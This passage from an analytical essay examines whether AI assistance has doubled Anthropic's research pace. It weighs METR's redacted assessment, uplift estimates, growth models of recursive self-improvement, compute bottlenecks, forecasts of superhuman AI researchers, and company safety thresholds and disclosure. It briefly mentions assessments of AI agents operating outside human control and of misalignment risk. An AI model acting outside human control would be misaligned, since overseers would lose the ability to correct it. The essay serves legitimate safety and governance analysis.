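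So the argument that AI is responsible requires it to have taken over from an earlier cause. Perhaps reinforcement learning or a bigger model brought a burst of progress, and by the time its effect faded, AI assistance had become strong enough to keep up the pace. This is possible, but a single continuing cause would be a simpler explanation. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. One Anthropic researcher preferred an explanation that readers see only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

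Readers can at least check whether AI helps researchers enough to produce such an effect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, calculate from METR's figures that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Simple arithmetic gives something similar. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its contribution is a factor of 1.8. (If the causes multiply each other, it is 2^0.8, or 1.74.)

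The published estimates of uplift differ enormously, and Greenblatt's rule translates each of them into an overall pace:

| Estimate of uplift per researcher | Uplift | Pace of better methods | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess, April 2026 | 1.55× | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| Kwa's guess, July 2026 | 2.5× | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| Anthropic's staff survey, March 2026 | 4× | 2.1× | 1.8× |
| Anthropic's informal polls, October 2026 | 12× | 3.9× | 2.9× |

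METR's 80% requires an uplift of about four, which is what Anthropic's staff reported in March. Kwa's more careful estimate would explain a little under half a doubling. AI tools improved between July and October, so the true uplift in October could well have been higher than his estimate. The October polls, taken at face value, give far too high a pace.

Cotra has an explanation for the high number. Assuming that labour and experiment compute matter equally, she estimates that AI has to speed up researchers by a factor of roughly four to nine to double the overall pace. But faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the human workforce still grows at its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold the new pace. She thinks the necessary uplift may be about ten after several months, which is close to what the staff reported, but she calls the number very uncertain.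 Her estimate could also weaken METR's conclusion, because if the true uplift is much lower than ten, then on her model AI can't explain most of the doubling.

Davidson avoids some of this guesswork by separating two causes of faster progress. A company can put more effort into research, or the same effort can yield more, as it did when reinforcement learning opened up easy gains. Sceptics who accept that progress is faster but doubt that AI increased the effort have to conclude that progress became easier to make.

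On this evidence, Anthropic's pace has probably risen, and AI assistance probably explains a substantial part of the rise, perhaps around half or more by October. The case for 80% depends on documents that outsiders can't read, and reinforcement learning and experiment compute could each have contributed more than METR allows for.

### What would settle it

Later results will settle part of the question about pace. If the old trend was 15 points a year, a company whose scores jumped once and then returned to that trend would gain 15 points by October 2027, while one improving at 1.9 times the old rate would gain 28.5. That difference is large enough to see despite the noise. Distinguishing a rate of 1.9 times from one of 1.63 times, which would give 24.5 points, may take several more years or much better tests. New benchmarks that the best models mostly fail would help, especially if older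 models are tested on them too, so that the link between old and new scores doesn't depend on a few results.

An independent group could test whether Google and Anthropic really differ by scoring both companies' public models on both indices. If Anthropic's line were straight on Google's index, the disagreement would come from the choice of benchmarks. If Anthropic's line bent on Google's index too, and Google's line stayed straight on AECI, the companies would have developed differently. The group should also include unreleased models, because the case against a single jump depends on them.

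Chan, Padarath and colleagues' compute efficiency metric avoids the problem of unequal steps. It measures the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score, and halving the compute saves half the chips at any level. If that compute used to fall to a third each year and now falls to a ninth, methods are improving twice as fast, because one year now brings the reduction that used to take two. Anthropic showed METR estimates of algorithmic progress but redacted them. Outsiders could learn a lot from just the ratio of the new rate to the old one, which would not reveal any method.

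Separating the causes requires figures on inputs. Anthropic could publish its number of researchers and its experiment compute as multiples of their 2024 trends, without revealing the absolute amounts. If experiment compute were five times its trend, Tadepalli's explanation would account for most of the acceleration. If both inputs were close to trend, he would be wrong, and the remaining explanations would be AI assistance and easier progress.

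Anthropic could then test whether reinforcement learning explains the past year's extra gains. It could train a series of small models with its October 2025 recipe, changing only the amount of reinforcement learning to match what it uses now. If these models achieved most of the extra gains, the main cause would be a method that people had already found. If they fell well short, the rest would have to come from research done after October 2025, and METR's explanation would look much stronger.

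## Whether faster progress feeds on itself

If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, mainly because of AI, the company could now stay at the new pace, fall back towards the old one or speed up again. Which happens depends on whether better AI adds to research effort faster than new improvements get harder to find. Economists first built a simple model of this for ordinary technology and now apply it to AI.

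### The threshold

Let *A* be the efficiency of a company's software, which doubles whenever better methods halve the training compute needed for a given capability. Let *E* be the research effort that goes into finding such methods. The model is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = c\,E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where the left side is the growth rate of *A* and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ is how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate. The exponent β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort gives half the growth rate once *A* has doubled.

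While people do the research, *E* depends on hiring. Once AI does it, *E* also depends on *A*. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version of this loop. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. If *E* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). As the software improves, the growth rate rises if λ/β is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

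Each doubling of *A* then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With β = 1, that is about 0.87 times as long if λ is 1.2 and 1.23 times as long if λ is 0.7. If the first doubling takes a year, the next four go like this:

| | AI does the research, λ = 1.2 | AI does the research, λ = 0.7 | Effort never grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 | 14.8 | 24 |
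| Third | 9.1 | 18.2 | 48 |
| Fourth | 7.9 | 22.4 | 96 |
| Fifth | 6.9 | 27.6 | 192 |
| All five | 3.9 years | 7.9 years | 31 years |

AI drives progress in the first two columns. Even when λ is 0.7, it cuts the time for five doublings from 31 years to 8. But progress accelerates by itself only when λ is 1.2. Evidence that AI now does much of the research therefore doesn't show which column we are in.

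*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same threshold as a reproduction number, like the one used for infectious diseases. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and die away if it is below 1. A laboratory can pass 1 before anyone notices a speed-up. It can also progress very fast while below 1, for instance because its research was already highly productive.

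### How a weak loop can double the pace

At present AI supplies only part of the effort, and companies keep adding people and chips. To allow for this, let *s* be the percentage by which research effort rises when *A* rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is then *S* = *s*λ/β, and the threshold is still 1. If people and chips keep growing at their old rates, software progress doesn't accelerate for ever when *S* is below 1. It settles at a new pace, which is the old one multiplied by

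$$\frac{1}{1-S}$$

If *S* is one half, each improvement leads, through AI, to a further improvement half as large, then one a quarter as large, and so on, for a total of twice the original. If *S* is 0.6, the total is 2.5 times the original. Under Greenblatt's rule, methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace. A lower *S* could be enough, because bigger training runs also make AI better at research.

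So a doubling is about what one would expect from a loop well below the threshold. The pace would rise for a year or two and then level off. This is the main reason METR's finding, even if entirely correct, doesn't show that an explosion has begun.

### Estimates of the loop's strength

The most careful attempt to quantify the loop is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by nine economists (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They ask whether AI could keep speeding up progress without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. When they state their results, they call this "self-sustaining acceleration" rather than use the disputed phrase in their title. They calculate the strength of the loop by multiplying three factors.

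1. **The return to research**, which is λ/β. If software has improved at a steady rate for years, effort must have grown just fast enough to make up for harder ideas. The ratio therefore equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both tripled every year, which gives a ratio of 1.
2. **The gain in capability from better software.** Data on past models suggest about 4.5 points on ECI for each doubling of efficiency.
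3. **The gain in research effort from more capable AI.** There is almost no direct evidence on this, so Cunningham and colleagues work out how large it would have to be.

Each additional ECI point takes about 15% more effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, for example, so for progress to feed on itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

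They then compare this with Anthropic's staff survey. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. If AI has since raised productivity fourfold, as the survey suggested, each point raised productivity by about 9%, because 16 successive increases of 9% multiply it by about 4. That puts *S* at a little under 0.6.

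This result could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, and point out that labour is only part of research effort. Under Greenblatt's rule, a fourfold uplift raises total effort only about 2.1-fold, or 5% a point. But published estimates of how fast AI software improves range up to tenfold a year. At tenfold, with nothing else changed, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9%. The average over 16 points may also understate the current gain per point, since the latest points have probably added more than the first ones.

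Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two members of the group, called the calibration "very loose" in a July note for METR (2026). They listed several reasons an acceleration might not last, but they did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

### When researchers run out of chips

The most serious objection to the simple loop is that AI researchers, like human ones, need chips for their experiments. *Effort* then has two inputs, research labour *L* and experiment compute *K*, and it matters how well one can replace the other. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu use the standard formula for this. If both inputs matter equally at the start, it is

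$$E = \left[\tfrac12 K^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + \tfrac12 L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution again, this time between researchers and chips. Above 1, clever researchers can largely make up for a lack of chips, perhaps by choosing experiments better. Below 1, they can't. If labour grows and the chips stay the same, effort grows like this:

| Growth in research labour | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
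|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 4.3× | 3.2× | 1.8× |
| 100× | 30× | 10× | 1.98× |
| 1,000× | 266× | 32× | almost 2× |

With σ at 0.5, even a million AI researchers could at most double the effort, so the loop must fade unless the company buys more chips. In the middle case, effort has no ceiling but rises only with the square root of labour, so λ/β has to exceed 2 instead of 1 for progress to accelerate by itself. The example with λ = 1.2, which accelerated before, would now slow down, with each doubling taking 1.32 times as long as the last.

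Better methods can also reduce the compute each experiment needs, which works like having more chips. That lowers the threshold again, but only if small experiments are a good guide to what works in the largest models.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily computing power and researchers can substitute for each other, from what AI companies spend. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the two were poor substitutes, we would expect companies to have spent a growing share of their budgets on researchers. They didn't, which suggests that σ is above 1. But perhaps computing power should be counted in experiments near the scale of the best current models rather than in chip-hours. Such experiments have become more expensive, and on that measure the same spending suggests that σ is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill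 and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Davidson thinks METR's assessment narrows the range a little. If extra labour were almost useless without faster growth in compute, Anthropic could not have doubled its pace mainly through AI while its training compute grew at the old rate. But he finds it plausible that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace, and the assessment doesn't test that more moderate view. Davidson also reports that METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, though METR wasn't confident and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several potential bottlenecks. In the table, a shortage of chips with σ at 0.5 is still fairly mild while effort rises from 1 to 1.5 times its old level, so a company could go through that stage without noticing much wrong.

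Training compute could be a bottleneck too. Cunningham and colleagues cite research which found that pretraining methods improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. In the extreme case, a new method is useless until a company can do a large enough training run, and automated researchers would soon have ideas that the company lacked the chips to use. But researchers may have found methods for large runs because their employers were paying for large runs. A company with a fixed number of chips might look for and find different methods.

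### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up of labour

Cotra's November estimate that AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, which she calls very uncertain, rests on four steps.

1. Anthropic's overall progress is about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.
2. Progress comes from better methods and from training compute. Growth in training compute hasn't sped up, so methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. To allow for uncertainty about AI's share, she uses 2 to 3.
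3. Better methods come from labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and experiment compute stays on its old trend, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, which is 4 to 9.
4. Easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, so the necessary speed-up keeps rising, to about 10 after several months.

She compares this to a time warp in which each researcher lives ten days for every day outside, and she doubts Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring more people, however many.

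The fourth step is the hardest to estimate, and its effect can grow quickly in the model. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and efficiency used to triple every year but now improves 2.5 times as fast. After three months the software is about 1.5 times as efficient as it would have been on the old trend, so ideas are 1.5 times as hard to find. Labour has to increase by the square of that factor to compensate, which raises the necessary speed-up from 6.25 to about 14. After a full year it would be about 170, far more than anyone at Anthropic reports.

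One of the assumptions must therefore be wrong. The pace may have doubled only recently, as dprkay guessed. Something other than AI may have caused much of the acceleration. Or the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow more slowly than assumed, which would raise λ/β and make a self-sustaining acceleration more likely.

Tadepalli disputes the large speed-up by asking what a company would give up to keep it. Under Greenblatt's rule, if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its best models. For Cotra's tenfold speed-up, the figures are 99% of researchers or 94% of compute. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates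 that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

That is a much better question than asking people how many times faster they feel. But the comparison was with GPT-5.2, which was already a capable model, so the answer leaves out any speed-up from GPT-5.2 itself. The answer also comes from a company other than Anthropic. It makes a tenfold speed-up at Anthropic hard to believe, but it doesn't show that the true figure is near 1.3.

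### Forecasts that assume compounding

Cotra then extrapolates from the tenfold estimate. As models improve, they should speed up researchers even more, and the researchers should then produce the next models sooner. If the acceleration compounds in this way, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". It compounds only if *S* is above 1, and the doubled pace doesn't show whether it is. The extrapolation is better read as what would follow from a strong loop than as evidence of one.

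Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as the point where a company would rather keep its automated researchers and fire all the people than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

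Feedback has a limited effect on their forecast of when the superhuman researcher will arrive. A straight-line projection of research taste, which assumes the current pace doesn't rise, gives a date of July or September 2027. Their full model, which includes further speed-up from automation, gives February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's findings. The full model also usually starts from a higher level of taste, so automation explains only part of the difference. Feedback matters far more after the superhuman researcher arrives, when the forecasters expect a jump to AI that outdoes experts in nearly every field.

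METR's finding had also surprised Lifland and colleagues. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as 1.7 times by November at under 4%. When something seems to happen despite such a low forecast probability, either the model or the measurement is off. They looked for the fault in the model but reached no strong conclusion.

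Until recently, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects it by 2030 and thinks it could arrive as early as next year. His reasons include METR's report and AI's rapid progress in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics. That progress is persuasive evidence about the parts of AI research that resemble mathematics, but weaker evidence about the rest, because models have done much worse on open-ended research questions.

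In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the head of the Alignment Research Center, who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that 2027 is a real possibility but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher that year at somewhat under 50%, and worries that others are overreacting. He adds that small changes in the rate of acceleration shift the dates dramatically. The model shows the same sensitivity. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the tenth takes about 6 months when *S* is 1.1 and 22 months when *S* is 0.9, and no existing measurement can distinguish these values.

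These forecasts shouldn't count as independent pieces of evidence. Most rely on the same METR assessment of the same company, and nearly all changed within the same three weeks. In February, before any of this, a simple model by Kwa projected 99% automation of AI research around 2032, according to METR's *Notes*.

### Why the acceleration might fade

A shortage of chips could weaken the loop, but so could AI running out of the kinds of improvements it is good at finding. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that hobbyists and researchers compete to train as fast as possible. When people do this work, each 1% gain costs about $2,500 in labour. The agents found their first gains cheaply, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while people kept finding more.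 The result comes from a single run on a small task, but it is one of the few direct measurements of how quickly returns fall as a company spends more on AI agents to do research.

The same group explains how this could produce a "growth spurt", a real acceleration that then ends. If AI can improve only the code behind half the cost of training, overall efficiency may rise quickly at first, but by Amdahl's law it can never more than double. While it lasted, the spurt would look just like the start of an explosion, and AI would be causing it. Growth would restart if AI got good at improving the other half.

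Some research also takes time that extra researchers can't shorten. A two-month training run takes two months however many people are waiting for it, and the next experiment often depends on the last one's result. Epoch AI thinks companies have usually learned to divide up work quickly enough for this not to matter much, with teams of cooperating agents as a recent example. That may change if automation multiplies the number of researchers within months, because coordination methods would have to improve just as fast.

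The delays are longer outside computing. Tadepalli points out that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, whereas many people with longer forecasts doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that is superhuman at everything. That step may need data from other fields. To run a factory or treat patients better than people do, an AI probably has to learn from the results of real factories and patients, which arrive slowly. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve software, from broad ones, which matter to the economy. The loop could then speed up software while everything else improved slowly.

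Competition between companies is a rough test of whether AI progress already feeds strongly on itself. If it did, the company with the best internal models should be pulling away from the others. Google DeepMind caught up considerably in the autumn of 2026, which Tadepalli counts as evidence against AI assistance playing a decisive role. It is evidence against any company having pulled far ahead so far. But Google could have made up for weaker internal models with its large supply of chips, and the gap between unreleased models may be wider than the gap between released ones.

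The two camps are closer than their headlines suggest. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks an intelligence explosion before 2029 is more likely than not, while Erdil puts the chance at about 20%. Patel had planned a debate, but the two agreed that even Erdil's estimate is high enough to justify serious preparation. For comparison, in August 2025 experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%.

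### What would settle it

The clearest sign that progress is feeding on itself would be a pace that keeps rising with each new model while compute and staff grow no faster than before. ECI rises by a roughly fixed number of points each time effective compute doubles, so steady exponential progress appears on it as a straight line. At a hypothetical current rate of 15 points every half-year, Anthropic would gain about 60 points over the next two years if the loop were weak and had already had most of its effect. It would gain 93 if each half-year's gain were 30% larger than the last, and 44 if each were 20% smaller. After one year the three totals would be 30, 34.5 and 27, which are too close for today's tests to distinguish.

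If the loop might be strong, it would be better to measure its parts than to wait two years. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. OpenAI has released one such figure. The share of its research compute that goes to internal coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months. The share can't keep growing at that rate for long, but the spending suggests that OpenAI finds the agents increasingly worth paying for. With regular figures, outsiders could track whether an extra ECI point adds 5%, 9% or 15% to research effort, and whether that number is rising.

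A company could test for a compute bottleneck within weeks by giving the same research problems to teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, each with either a small or a large budget of chips for experiments. If 1,000 agents with the small budget found hardly more than 100 did, σ would be low and the loop would need new chips to keep going. If they found several times as much, the strongest reason to expect the loop to fade would be gone. As a cheaper test, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

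## Who can check a company's claim

Nearly every test that could settle these disputes requires figures that only the companies have. Outsiders can run benchmarks on public models and read what companies choose to publish. From this they can see that models are improving, but they learn little about why, and nothing about models that only a company's staff can use.

The delay before release matters more as development speeds up. Suppose a company uses each model internally for three months before releasing it, and starts building the next one immediately. If the next model takes six months to build, it is half finished when outsiders first test its predecessor, but if AI cuts the building time to three months, it is already complete. Brinsa singles out one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment of Anthropic, the day a model became available to most of the company's employees. The public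 normally sees only release dates.

### What METR could see and print

METR had more access than outsiders usually get, and Brinsa reports that it exceeded METR's expectations. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic therefore produced the scores that make a lasting speed-up look more likely than a single jump. METR could question the staff about those scores but couldn't rerun the tests.

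Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the published text. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. At the top of the assessment, METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the supporting evidence METR found most informative. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

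Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published this reason without endorsing it. According to Brinsa, METR added that readers now had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Fear of helping competitors is a believable reason for a company to withhold details. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in an earlier pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI agents inside the companies might start operating outside human control. Apart from exceptions that METR marked in the text, none of the four held back anything important to the report's conclusions. Competitors probably have less to gain from that subject than from learning how a rival doubled its pace. But the details that would help a competitor are often the ones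 that would show whether AI caused the doubling.

Liam Byrne, as chair of a British House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full text. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. White called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

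That day, Byrne (2026) replied under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He pointed out that a good reason not to publish something isn't a reason to keep it from a committee that would read it in private. Anthropic might fear leaks, and the members would need technical help to understand the material, but the company has already shown it to METR, so it needs a further reason to refuse Parliament. In the United States, Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, although he would rather have a redacted assessment than none.

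### The thresholds companies set themselves

Companies also publish safety policies that name, in advance, the abilities or events that should put them on alert. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, the company meets this threshold when two things are true:

1. It observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
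2. The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating that research, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its own the Frontier Safety Framework. Companies revise these documents, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Company and version | Threshold | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Dramatic acceleration | Progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI |
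| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Acceleration | Use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
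| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

A laboratory whose pace had exactly doubled because of AI would probably meet Anthropic's test. It would have to become another 2.5 times as fast to meet OpenAI's Critical test on pace. It is unclear whether it would meet Google's acceleration test, because Google gave no number for "substantially". Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant acceleration, and it decided for itself what would count as significant.

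Anthropic's test includes a number, but the result still depends on the baseline. Suppose a company's index rose by an average of 15 points a year in the old period, and by 18 points a year during that period's fastest sustained stretch. A current gain of 28.5 points a year would be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the fastest stretch. METR's main figure uses the earlier trend as its baseline, and Brinsa notes that a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later rise look larger than it is. The test also depends on when AI began to contribute "much", and only Anthropic's staff have the records needed to decide that.

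METR's estimate of 1.9 also has a margin of error, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If future intervals have the same proportions, a company that waits until the bottom of the interval reaches 2 won't act until its central estimate is about 2.5, while one that acts when the top reaches 2 will do so at about 1.4. The second rule is better for an early warning, because a false alarm leads to some unnecessary caution, whereas a late alarm could leave the company unprepared for much faster progress.

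### How Anthropic applied its own test

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had on 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), its public position was that AI had made research significantly faster, but the company didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. The private version was less definite, with a central estimate of a speedup of just below two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

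METR, which had calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because 1.97 and 1.2 are both less than two, and a reader of the public version couldn't tell which was closer to Anthropic's estimate. If Anthropic really thought its estimate was too high, "below two" was its honest best guess, but it should have said how close to two that guess was and how unsure it felt.

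On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public learned this nearly four months after the date in question. That same week, Cotra reported that Anthropic had told prospective investors, in the filing for its share offering, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, she thought the company had already met it, though she hadn't seen the unredacted version.

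Some of this disagreement comes from mixing up two comparisons. The August statement compared the pace of progress with what it would have been without AI, while the threshold compares it with an earlier pace. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would then be making progress about 1.67 times as fast (2/1.2). Anthropic could truthfully say that AI hadn't doubled its speed and still have crossed its own threshold, since the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling.

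Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, could have asked for an outside review of the August report without waiting for METR to look at it. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust hadn't done so.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. The "dramatic acceleration" threshold addresses this possibility.

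METR did accept Anthropic's conclusion. Since the model's release, METR's own tests had shown that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It considered the company's argument poor, and a reader who simply trusted the company would have had no way to notice the weakness. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text in response.

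Such reviews have depended on the company's permission. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to block or redact their review of another part of the August report. It did neither, and the changes it prompted were minor. Still, a reviewer who knows the company has a veto may soften the text in advance. Under terms Anthropic announced in October, it can't veto METR's reports but can still require redactions.

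### Motives on both sides

Many critics, rather than debating thresholds, suspect that companies talk about self-improvement because it is profitable. Mark Riedl expressed this suspicion when he described companies jumping on the "hype train", and the timing of Anthropic's claims gives it some support. Tom's Hardware points out that the figures in the company's June essay were self-reported and unaudited, and that they appeared days after it had filed to go public. Investors have reason to pay more for a company's shares if they believe its AI is about to speed up its own research.

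Regulation could also give a company a reason to exaggerate. According to White's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. Claims that self-improvement is imminent strengthen the case for such a law, and a large company might find it easier to comply with the law than its smaller competitors would.

But a company can also gain by understating. If it admits that it has crossed its own threshold, it could face regulators, frightened customers and questions about why it hasn't slowed down. Competitors would also learn that its methods work. Anthropic's August report fits this motive better than the hype theory. To impress investors, Anthropic could have published "roughly two, and possibly more", which its private version would have supported, but it chose less impressive wording.

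The statement to investors is harder to interpret. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that shareholders can't later sue over something they weren't told, so the wording alone doesn't show whether "may imminently meet" is a boast or a legal precaution.

A company that profits from a claim may still be right, but its motive affects how far anyone should believe the claim when the company's word is the only evidence. Meta's letter of July 2025, OpenAI's "early signs" and Koray Kavukcuoglu's interview gave no figures, so motive is a strong reason to doubt them. It is a weaker reason to doubt the estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled, because METR saw the data, took no payment and hadn't expected the result. METR also has interests of its own. It needs companies to keep giving it access, which might make it too gentle, and it exists because people worry about dangerous AI, which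 might make it too quick to see acceleration.

### What disclosure would let outsiders judge

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published six weeks before METR's assessment, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. Companies don't make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. Accountants can audit private books because published rules define revenue, but no comparable rules define how much of a speed-up is due to AI. Even an evaluator with perfect access would therefore have to rely on judgement.

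A company could start by making its threshold precise. Before seeing the next results, it would name the index, the baseline period and the models to include, and state whether it will act on the central estimate or on one end of the interval. Anthropic could do this for its "dramatic acceleration" test without revealing any research methods.

The company could then publish the index score of its best internal model every quarter, along with the date most staff began using it. Competitors would learn a few months early how good the model was, but not how to build it. An evaluator should rerun a sample of the benchmarks on the unreleased models, so that the company's word is no longer the only evidence for the scores.

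Some evidence has to stay secret, and the best remedy may be to let more outsiders examine it. Anthropic could show three independent teams the same private file and have each estimate AI's share of the acceleration before talking to the others. If they estimated 75%, 80% and 85%, the public could put some trust in METR's 80% without seeing the evidence. Estimates of 30%, 60% and 90% would show that the file doesn't settle the question. One of the teams could work for a government or advise a committee like Byrne's.

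Secrets about research methods also become less sensitive over time. Anthropic could agree to release the redacted passages after about a year, except any that METR agreed were still dangerous to publish.

Forecasts would allow a quicker check. Anthropic gave METR predictions of how a future model would score. It could give METR such predictions in advance and publish them when the model comes out, along with its assumptions about compute, staff and help from AI. If the predictions kept coming true, and were more accurate than simply extending the old trend, outsiders would have reason to think the company understands how fast it is progressing. They would still need to know how much the predictions depended on the assumption about help from AI, which Anthropic could show by publishing a second forecast without that assumption.
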